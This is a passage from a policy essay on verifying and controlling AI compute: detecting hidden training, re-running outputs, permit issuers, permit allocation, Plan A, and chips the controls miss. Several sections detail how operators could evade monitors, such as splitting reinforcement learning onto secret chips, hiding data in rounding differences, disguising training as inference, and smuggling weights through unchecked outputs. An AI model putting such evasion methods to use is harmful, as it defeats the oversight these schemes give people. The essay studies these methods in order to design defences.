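Clymer cites experiments in which groups exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss of performance, and others that compressed the updates about a hundredfold. From a further experiment, he estimates that racks could train separately for four days between exchanges. An update for DeepSeek-R1, compressed a hundredfold, would be about 13 gigabytes and take 37 hours to send at 100 kB/s, so even the strictest limit in the table would leave enough time to send it. The estimate combines savings from separate experiments, and a real run might not achieve all of them at once.

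Lucid replies that DiLoCo requires each group to hold a complete copy of the model, which is impossible if the model needs 16 racks. This answer works for the enormous model in its example, but a medium-sized model fits in one rack, so the operator can put a copy in each. Methods like DiLoCo also make it risky to exempt small clusters from monitoring. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers may arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring rules.

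### Re-running a sample of outputs

An inspector can check the content of a rack's traffic as well as its quantity. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator registers the weights and the program that runs them.
2. Network taps, devices that copy or record passing data, log what enters and leaves the servers.
3. The inspector picks some of the logged requests at random, and a separate group of chips runs them again.
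4. The inspector compares the new outputs with the recorded ones.

A small sample is enough to catch repeated cheating. If the inspector re-runs 1 per cent of outputs and can recognise every false one, an operator who substitutes 300 outputs has a 95 per cent chance of being caught.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect taps between servers to be easier to build than taps beside each chip, where data moves at terabytes per second. Both the operator and the inspector would examine the taps, since each might fear the other had tampered with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps that record only fingerprints of customers' requests and the replies, and leaves the re-running to a separate facility.

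Exact comparison is difficult because chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Even when the operator is honest, two runs of the same computation can differ slightly and occasionally produce different words. If the inspector tolerates small differences, the operator can hide data in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that widely used inference software can repeat its calculations exactly without slowing down, provided that the operator records the right information and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip on different hardware by imitating the chips' rounding in software.

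Another method allows small differences but measures how much data they could hide. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely the registered model was to choose each token, given the random numbers it used. On a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5 per cent of the output's information capacity could still be used to smuggle data out, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If a service sends about 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model through it would take more than 200 days instead of one. The method is meant to stop weight theft, but hidden training needs a similar channel to get its results out.

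Re-running needs spare chips and a copy of the weights. If the weights are encrypted, the key server also has to release the key to the checking facility, and the developer has to trust whoever runs that facility. The facility would also process customers' conversations. Lucid Computing, which markets its own approach as simpler, acknowledges that re-running could give stronger guarantees.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes ways for a data centre to prove that its workload is compartmentalised without exposing this confidential information. A workload is compartmentalised if it divides into small jobs that anyone with the registered program could repeat separately, each from a small input and with limited computation. Inference naturally has this property. A request of a million text tokens takes up about 2 MB, whereas one training step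 for DeepSeek-V3 depends on at least 5.4 TB of data left by earlier steps, over two million times as much. The paper argues that no large training run could pass as compartmentalised, even with an algorithm designed to cheat.

This difference in size would also help with medium-sized models. A model with 20 billion weights needs at least 160 gigabytes to train, which is still 80,000 times the size of that request. Fine-tuning is harder to rule out because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only a small set of added weights, so far less data has to carry over from one step to the next.

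### Classifying work from telemetry and power use

Nvidia chips already report telemetry, such as power use, temperature and memory use. A cloud company can collect it from its own machines without looking at a customer's model or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a program to recognise training from nine telemetry readings taken once a second. They used about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of chip.

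The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it wrongly labelled 3.1 per cent of samples from other work as training. If only one sample in a hundred came from training, about three alarms in four would be false. An inspector would therefore have to combine many samples before acting, or raise the threshold for an alarm and miss more training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. Its lowest detection rates, between 43 and 87 per cent, were against an opponent who had studied an earlier version of the classifier and mixed small amounts of training with inference. LoRA training was the hardest to detect.

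These rates assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips usually cannot alter what the cloud company measures, but a company that owns its chips can send false readings. To prevent this, the chip would have to protect and sign the readings, and attest that the monitoring software was unchanged.

A sensor outside the chip avoids part of this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter for a whole data centre. Chips in a large training run compute and then exchange gradients about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls at that rate, which a meter taking two readings a second can track.

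| Study | Source of data | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise | Cost of the disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 98.2 per cent of all samples classified correctly | 43 per cent detected | Not given as a single figure |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one real chip | 97 per cent of all recordings classified correctly | 48 to 88 per cent detected, or at least 98 per cent with an added rule | Training 28 to 69 per cent slower |
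| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building meter | At least 96 per cent detected in five minutes | At least 87 per cent detected in a day | 93 to 267 per cent more computation |

The building meter is the cheapest to install, but it would easily miss a medium-sized run. In the simulation, the hidden run used 90 per cent of the peak power available for AI work, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning runs counted as normal background. A run on one rack in a large data centre would look like part of that background. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could find a single chip being used for training, but inspectors would need access to every monitored machine and would probably have to be on site constantly.

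### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder for all these methods to detect, because the model's attempts at problems are inference and only the later adjustment of the weights looks like ordinary training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification may become less reliable as training and inference become more alike. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their 867 training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning for future work.

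Clymer describes how a developer could split training between declared and secret chips. The declared chips, 95 per cent of the total, would generate the model's attempts at tasks. The other 5 per cent, in a secret data centre, would use those attempts to adjust the weights and would send back new versions of the model. The declared chips would run only inference, so a classifier monitoring them would not detect training.

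At 100 kB/s, sending each new version of a 100-gigabyte model would take about 12 days. Clymer suggests splitting the model into independent parts of about 3 gigabytes, each of which would take about eight hours to send. Developers normally update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but he thinks they could tolerate a delay of hours.

The attempts also have to pass the network taps when they leave the declared chips. They come from a changing model, so an inspector who re-ran them on the registered model would get different outputs. Clymer estimates that prototypes of re-running leave about 1 per cent of the output unchecked, and that a developer could send only the most useful attempts through this gap. He may be too optimistic about the developer's chances, because he also cites a study in which performance began to fall when developers kept only one attempt in 16,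 or about 6 per cent.

He proposes three countermeasures and expects any one of them to make training impractical with current algorithms:

- The inspector accounts for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory. It measures how much the declared requests need and compares this with what the chips can provide.
- The operator erases the chips' memory every few minutes and reloads only approved weights, so a new version never finishes arriving. To leave no room for a hidden model, the erasure has to cover more than 99.99 per cent of the memory.
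- Re-running leaves a gap of less than 0.01 per cent. That is 50 times smaller than the gap measured for the model with 30 billion weights.

Clymer first wrote that nobody had shown a prototype that met any of these targets. In a later note, he wrote that memory accounting and more precise re-running were probably workable on short notice. He expects developers to need at least a year to work around such measures, unless AI systems greatly speed up their research.

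An operator could train a medium-sized model by reinforcement learning without a secret data centre, because one rack can both generate the attempted answers and update the weights. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6×10^23 FLOP. Lucid's example rack could perform that in 24 days at its training speed, though generating text would use the chips less efficiently. A limit on traffic between racks would not affect this, but accounting for the rack's computation would expose it, because customers' requests could not explain three or four weeks of work. Neither accounting nor re-running the model to check its outputs would expose an operator who used the registered model to generate training data for a later one, since every output would match the re-run.

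### Several layers in one data centre

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that a cheater who defeats one still has to get past the others. The layers include security features in the chips, network taps, and reports from employees who know what the machines are doing. Combining them helps only if they fail in different ways. For example, a company that can falsify its chips' readings may still be unable to alter a sealed power meter or stop an engineer from talking to an inspector.

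*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a system that combines re-running computations on several independent machines with resource accounting, memory erasure and physical surveillance. The system's records would link each pass through a model to a particular chip and time. An inspector could use them to look for training and to check that a data centre had run only approved models.

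A permit issuer could require such records before renewing an operator's daily permit. It would have to decide how large a mismatch justified refusing renewal, and how quickly a person should review an alarm. If it refused automatically whenever a classifier labelled a workload as training, a false alarm could shut down a hospital's model the next day.

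## Who issues permits and how they are shared out

An issuer that can refuse a permit can stop a hospital's model as easily as a criminal's. If it also limits the total number of permits, it decides how much each operator may run. The issuer's choices therefore determine who gains and loses from a permit scheme, even if the hardware works perfectly.

### Who could sign

A national agency would be the easiest issuer to set up, because a government already has legal power over companies on its territory. The agency could fine an operator that lied, send inspectors and defend its refusals in court. It could not control chips abroad unless they accepted its signing key, and foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid chips that did. It would also sign permits for its own government's projects, and other countries would have to trust it to apply the same standards to those projects as to any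 others.

An international body could reassure rival governments, but would take longer to build. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would grow in five phases. It would start by testing leading models and would try out data-centre inspections only in the last phase. A separate agreement on chips would begin with unique IDs and a registry. A permit issuer needs both the registry and the inspections, so an international issuer would come late in this plan.

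*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a stronger organisation that would concentrate most of the computing power for leading models in a few secure facilities. Its decision-making would at first be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries shared control of their coal and steel industries in the 1950s. If the organisation ran the facilities itself, it could stop a model by switching off the machines, so it would hardly need permits.

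Cloud companies could start soonest, since they already decide which customers may use a model. But they earn money from inference, and some develop models of their own, so they would be licensing themselves and their competitors. They also have no authority over operators who own their own chips. They would be better suited to distributing permits signed by someone else.

Several parties could also sign together. With five signers, the number of signatures a permit needs determines how many must refuse before a model stops:

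| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | One friendly government can keep a dangerous model running |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Three governments can act together against the other two |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any government can shut down a rival's services |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest two opposite arrangements. To prevent abuse, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running, so nobody's chips would stop unless all of those states agreed. To preserve the balance of power, each bloc could instead have the ability to disable much of the others' AI computing. They don't expect countries to use this veto regularly. It would be meant to help a country that had fallen behind negotiate for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

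### Rules for everybody and permits for one operator

The flexHEG reports distinguish a ruleset, which every chip enforces in the same way, from a discretionary licence, which an authority can refuse to one user. A ruleset might stop every chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. No state could rewrite the rules alone, so none could abandon them overnight. A state that could manufacture its own chips could leave gradually by making chips without the controls, but the others would have time to react.

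A ruleset also requires less surveillance, although a chip cannot detect every kind of misuse on its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block the most dangerous kinds of training and developers share test results for other powerful models.

A discretionary licence covers cases that cannot be decided automatically on the chip, but it gives the issuing authority power over individual users. It could also help when a government reports that some of its chips are missing and rivals suspect a secret data centre, because proof that nobody was signing licences for those chips would give the rivals less reason to worry.

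Region locking gives an authority less discretion. A chip stops working if it cannot confirm that it is close enough to an approved server. Whoever owns the servers can decide where chips may run but cannot single out one device.

Controls on medium-sized models would need both fixed rules and permits that somebody can refuse. An inference cap can be set by rule because it can be the same for everybody, but stopping a particular fraud operation requires somebody who can refuse it a permit.

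### Vetoes, expiry and the fallback

Aarne and Petrie describe a simple way to change a ruleset. A few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign each new version. Every version expires after a set time, such as three months, so owners cannot keep old rules indefinitely. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a majority of them can extend the current version.

Because every approver has a veto, nobody can easily use the rules for political ends. But a new restriction passes only if even the approver least worried about the danger accepts it. Voting would be faster, but if five votes out of seven were enough, a state with fewer than three votes could not block a change, and the others could slow down a type of chip that only that state used. Major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

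Expiry creates a different danger. Without the option to extend, all chips would lock whenever negotiations failed. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls could refuse to sign the next version, which would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

Making extensions easy would create another loophole. A state could agree to stricter rules in public and then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

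An expired chip could also fall back to a basic ruleset instead of locking. If the fallback allowed most uses except AI research and development, a failed negotiation would do much less damage, and the approvers might not need extensions. States might also accept majority voting, because a state that disliked the new rules could let its chips revert to the old minimum. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to reject being shut out of advanced research indefinitely, and they consider the fallback too difficult for early chips. In a scheme for medium-sized models, the fallback would also have to block the encrypted models; otherwise an operator could keep running one after the issuer refused a permit.

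Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. Chips could block all large jobs at first, and the approvers would then add exceptions for approved models. Owners would have no reason to fear future rules, but the approvers could not respond to a newly discovered danger or force owners to fix a security flaw.

### When a state gains by leaving

A joint scheme lasts only if its members prefer it to a race. Aarne and Petrie model this with two rival states. They set the value of cooperation at 1. *W* is the value of winning an uncontrolled race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither state gains by leaving if:

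*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, leaving is worthwhile only for a state with at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much each government wants to win. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges is probably unrealistic.

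In the model, agreements that only verify what states are doing are preferable to binding rulesets. If one state cheats and the others detect it, they can respond in kind at once. Under a binding ruleset, the other states' chips would still obey the rules while the cheater's did not, which would give the cheater a better chance of winning. Joint permits share this weakness, because the cheater could also refuse to sign permits for the other states.

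### Two operators and 100 permits

A permit scheme can check operators without limiting the total. If the issuer does set a limit, it needs a way to share out the permits. Suppose it signs 100 permits a month, each for a billion text tokens, and has two applicants:

- A software company can use up to 80 permits, each worth $5,000 to it.
- A hospital group can use up to 60. It needs 20 for urgent scans, worth $8,000 each, and would use the other 40 to sort old records, worth $2,000 each.

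| Method | Company's permits | Hospitals' permits | Total value of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, company applies first and asks for everything | 100 (20 unused) | 0 | $400,000 |
| First come, hospitals apply first | 40 | 60 | $440,000 |
| Equal fixed quotas | 50 | 50 | $470,000 |
| Auction | 80 | 20 | $560,000 |
| Equal quotas, then trading | 80 | 20 | $560,000 |

Issuing permits first come, first served takes the issuer little effort but rewards speed and hoarding. A company has reason to ask for more permits than it needs, because unused ones cost it nothing and might protect it from a shortage next month. A large firm can also apply within seconds, while a small one may need weeks to prepare the paperwork.

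Fixed quotas guarantee the hospitals a share, but some permits are used to sort old records when the company could do more valuable work with them. In an auction, the permits go to the highest bidders. If all winners pay the highest losing bid, the price is $2,000 and the issuer collects $200,000. If the issuer cut the total from 100 permits to 80, the price would rise to $5,000. The hospitals would still get their 20, but pay $100,000 for them instead of $40,000.

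If permits are given out free and then traded, they end up being put to the same uses, but the operators keep the money. The hospitals could sell the company 30 permits at $3,500 each, for a total of $105,000, and both would be better off than with fixed quotas alone. Hoarding now costs an operator the money it could have made by selling its unused permits. A rich company might still buy permits to keep them from a competitor. Short expiry dates would make this more expensive, and the issuer could limit how many permits one operator may hold.

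An auction measures what operators can pay, which may differ from what they need. Suppose the hospitals are in a poor country and can spend only $1,500 per permit. If the issuer signed 80 permits, the company would win all of them and the hospitals could not process the urgent scans. With equal free quotas of 40, the hospitals could keep the 20 permits they needed and sell the rest.

The price an operator will pay for inference does not show whether it will be used to save lives or to commit fraud, so the issuer would have to screen buyers before any sale. The permit protocol makes this easier because each permit names a particular chip. To sell a permit, an operator would need the issuer to cancel it and sign a new one for the buyer's chip.

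The price of permits also depends on how scarce chips are. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production was limiting the growth of AI computing by May 2026, and rising costs threatened to price out researchers. If the existing chips could not use all the permits on offer, permits would be almost worthless. Operators would pay more for permits and less for chips if the issuer signed fewer permits than the chips could use.

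### Published proposals for tradable permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing, based on the carbon market the European Union launched in 2005. The permits would be weighted by risk to give developers a financial reason to make their systems safer and submit to independent tests.

Suppose the company's model in the earlier example has not passed an independent test, so the company needs two permits for every billion text tokens. Each permit is then worth only $2,500 to it. In an auction of 100 permits, it would win 80 and pay $2,500 for each. Those permits would cover only 40 billion tokens and cost as much as the work was worth. With a tested model, the company would process 80 billion tokens and come out $240,000 ahead, so it could afford to spend up to that much on passing the test.

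Christoph argues that regulating physical computing power avoids subjective judgements about what a model can do. But somebody has to make such judgements to set the weights, and a small change in a weight could be worth millions to a large developer.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes "AI Allowances" that would cap inference but not training. Companies above a set amount of computation would receive yearly allowances of electrical power for running their models, such as ten allowances of one megawatt each. At 1,200 watts per chip, ten megawatts could supply about 8,300 B200s, not counting power for cooling and other equipment.

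The cap in *AI Cap-and-Trade* is meant to make companies use less computation and electricity. A company that doubled its efficiency could produce twice as much text with the same allowance, which would be a success for the environment but would weaken a cap meant to limit fraud or hacking. The paper also describes credit systems, in which companies above a baseline buy credits from others. Because these systems do not cap the total, they leave growing economies more room but cannot limit total inference.

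### Shares for countries

The United States has tried fixed limits for countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave close allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and set tight caps for a second group of countries. Companies in that group could import more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict standards, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The rule limited how many chips a country could buy but not how much anyone could run them. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

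Each country's share of permits would depend heavily on how quotas were calculated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, so quotas based on current capacity would give American operators about three-quarters of the permits. Quotas based on population would give them about 4 per cent, and they would have to buy most of the permits they needed from abroad. A poor country could earn a lot from such sales, but its government might sell permits that local hospitals and companies needed.

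Christoph would instead spend auction revenue on AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. This could help countries that have too few chips to use a quota, if the governments collecting the money agree to send it abroad.

Some proposals avoid the need to ration ordinary inference by limiting only AI companies' own research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the computation these companies use for research and development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Hospitals would not need permits under either rule, but the regulator would have to distinguish research from other work inside the same company.

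### Aguirre's four steps

Keep the Future Human sets out one way to move from national to international control:

1. **Pause.** The US government asks companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It opens talks with other countries and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse to do the same.
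2. **American oversight.** Within about a year, companies must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the operators of AI hardware must report how much computation it does. Chip makers must add controls, including the governor's regular permission for large, fast clusters.
3. **International oversight.** The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members adopt rules at least as strict as the American ones and restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay outside.
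4. **International enforcement.** The hardware reports directly to the agency as well as to its operator. The agency and its members agree on limits, which become law in each member country.

Permits would therefore begin in the second step, before other countries had any say. The requirements would cover every chip maker that does business with the US government, so American rules could affect chips used abroad. Other countries might fear that the United States would never give up this power. In the last step, usage reports would go to the new agency, but the plan leaves open who would then run the governor. It also sets upper limits without dividing a total among countries or companies.

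### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a more detailed plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents this plan, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that under the deal the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to secure data centres that both sides could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan by hardlyworking1, training would stop during the negotiations and resume under rules that forced leading companies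 to publish their methods.

From the early 2030s, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend roughly ten years making AI safe. Alexander writes that going more slowly would also be risky, because arms-control agreements tend to collapse and a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might eventually succeed.

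*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles: buying time, making research transparent, spreading AI among several countries and companies, and keeping progress reversible. To keep progress reversible, China and the United States would destroy the computing capacity built since their deal if the deal broke down, which the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each country could easily seize the other's.

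Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips would let either government halt them at any time. This is the mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe, with two signers who must both agree. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, but they would have little or no vote.

### How the two governments would settle a dispute

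*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan explains how each government could destroy the other's computing but not how they would decide what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a system that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and shout until China agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

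The critic argues that governments sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Without such a procedure, they would hesitate to leave so much of their economies exposed to a rival. A country that depended less on AI chips might start the destruction because its rival would lose more. Experts would also probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a nuclear launch.

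A member of the team that wrote the plan replied that they had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal. He thought transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the current situation even if governments had to settle each case as it came up.

Aarne and Petrie's voting rules would fill part of this gap because they determine what happens when talks fail, but they work poorly with only two approvers. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, either government can secretly keep using them, and if both are required, either can lock all the chips by refusing to sign. A third approver would help only if both governments trusted it, and the critic doubts that either would give anyone else the deciding vote.

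### Surveillance and concentrated power

The same critic warns that Plan A would let governments read almost everything people do with AI, because optical taps in the data centres would give them access to inference as plain text. According to the critic, the plan caps consumer services that keep no user data at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, while services without this protection could use up to 100 billion. If both caps were reached, the private services would have about a millionth as much computing power as the others.

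In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that the chip rules resemble ordinary regulation of companies. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as American drug makers and pharmacies do for controlled medicines. He says those medicine rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, yet a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs $14. He expects the regulatory burden on the chip industry to rise from about average to heavier than in 95 per cent of industries.

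He also argues that people already accept much closer surveillance. Banks check their customers' payments, and months before a user killed eight people in Canada, OpenAI's staff debated whether to tell the police about the user's violent posts. Plan A would require some consumer services to keep no records of such conversations.

His comparison addresses the fear that the state would monitor everyone who owns a laptop. It applies less well to the taps, which could let inspectors read private conversations, something a pharmacy inspector cannot do. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using checks that reveal only whether an approved model ran, but both governments would have to keep using those checks even when they would benefit from learning more. The plan's author replied to the critic that Plan A would also work with far more private inference and without a ban on new open weights.

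Alexander argues that an uncontrolled race would probably leave one company or government dominant. Plan A aims for about ten companies, in three to six countries, to each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. But he concedes that a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open weights, and leave out the duty to publish research. A commenter on the critique argues that governments negotiating such a deal would always have reason to choose the version that gives them more control. A permit scheme has the same problem, because a government could set up a system for refusing permits without adding a right of appeal.

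### Export conditions and a suspended model in 2026

The American government moved closer to some of these controls in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. Alexander lists several of these conditions. Chip makers must identify their customers and show that those customers identify their own customers. They must also certify that the sites where the chips will be kept are physically secure, and an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. Customers must promise to inform the US government before disclosing the weights of any model they train on the chips.

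These conditions resemble the register and the checks on applicants that a permit issuer would need. But they do not stop a chip from running without a permit, and a duty to report the release of weights is much weaker than a duty to encrypt them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) cites some researchers' estimates that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million H200s under the policy. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so a million of them together could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Aguirre's limit for a single system.

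According to Alexander, the government also temporarily banned a model that was already in use, Anthropic's Claude Fable, because of concern that people could use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. He describes the rules for such models as unsettled and says companies informally hold back releases until they can satisfy the government. In effect, the government issues permits at its discretion, without published rules. The ban needed no special hardware because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself, so the government had to deal with only one company.

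## Chips, models and users that the controls do not reach

A permit issuer would have to deal with thousands of owners, which the American government did not have to do when it suspended Claude Fable. Many of these owners already have chips or models that no permit scheme covers.

These gaps are most serious in combination. A chip that works without permits still cannot run an encrypted model, because the key server won't send it the key. Running a model with published weights still uses up permits if the chip requires them. To escape all the controls, an operator needs both readable weights and an uncontrolled chip. An operator with enough uncontrolled chips can also train its own model.

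| Gap | Estimated size | Controls it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips already sold | About 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | Permits and inference caps, unless owners install new firmware |
| Chips made outside the scheme | Under 1 million H100 equivalents made in China by the end of 2025 | All three, if the country stays outside |
| Undeclared data centres | Perhaps 330,000 to 660,000 H100 equivalents | Permits, caps and inspections, and the duty to encrypt models trained there |
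| Consumer devices | Together, enough to train 10 to 20 leading models | Permits and caps, for models small enough to run on them |
| Published open weights | Models up to about a year behind the best | Encryption, and any rule enforced through the decryption key |

### AI chips already sold

An H100 equivalent measures computing speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. The measure ignores memory, which matters a great deal for inference.

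In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a higher figure, about 22 million at the end of 2025, because it treats 660,000 H100 equivalents as roughly 3 per cent of the total. Either figure could be far off, because chip makers rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips usually extend by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction.

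The stock of chips is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate from 22 million, it would reach 55 million by the end of 2026. If every chip sold after that had the controls, the older chips would make up 40 per cent of the stock after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three. But Petrie and Aarne allow manufacturers one to four years to change their designs, and at this rate each year of delay would multiply the uncontrolled stock by 2.5.

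Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government could order these five companies to install new firmware and accept inspectors. The other 29 per cent, about 6.4 million H100 equivalents, is spread over many more owners. An agreement with only the leading AI developers would miss even more, since Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably goes to other users.

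### Chips made or kept outside the scheme

China is the main country that could supply its own chips. By Epoch AI's count, it has received about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it made itself, while the United States has received 72 per cent. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI warns in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that rated speed may not reflect real performance.

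The smuggling study puts legal imports and Chinese-made chips together at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. At least 220,000 of those were Nvidia H20s, so a rough ceiling for Chinese production is one million. That is a small share of the world's stock, but a medium-sized model needs few chips. MIRI's figure is 1,300 H100s for a three-month training run of 10^25 FLOP. If China stayed outside the scheme, none of the three controls would apply to models that its companies trained and ran on Chinese-made chips.

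Undeclared data centres are harder to count because their owners hide them. Smuggling estimates give some idea of how many chips can go missing under existing rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method was to add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. After discounting for false allegations and failed attempts, then scaling up for undetected smuggling, Epoch got a median of about 530,000. The other method was to multiply the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess is that investigators find a quarter of it, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

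One of the alleged cases shows that a register of chips can help show that some are missing, but not where they are. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is about 50,000 chips, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

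A Chinese government that joined a scheme could bring many smuggled chips into the register, since selling them is legal inside China and they are not necessarily in secret buildings. The AI Futures Project expects the American and Chinese governments to find all but 1.5 per cent of existing chips under Plan A. For the stock at the end of 2025, the remainder would be about 330,000 H100 equivalents, half of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips.

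Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over the other side. This is reassuring about superintelligence but has little bearing on medium-sized models, because on MIRI's figures 330,000 H100s could complete about 250 training runs of 10^25 FLOP every three months.

Public records are too incomplete to narrow these estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because information is so scarce. A data centre missing from a public list may still be well known to its government, so these figures don't show how much owners have hidden.

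Small sites are also harder to notice than large ones. Alexander notes that the largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Epoch AI's totals imply about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100 equivalent, or roughly twice that with cooling and other equipment. The 1,300 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore draw about 1.7 megawatts, and 16 chips about 21 kilowatts. An inspector looking for unusual power use could find the 1,300-chip site but would probably miss the 16-chip one.

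### What it takes to run a published model

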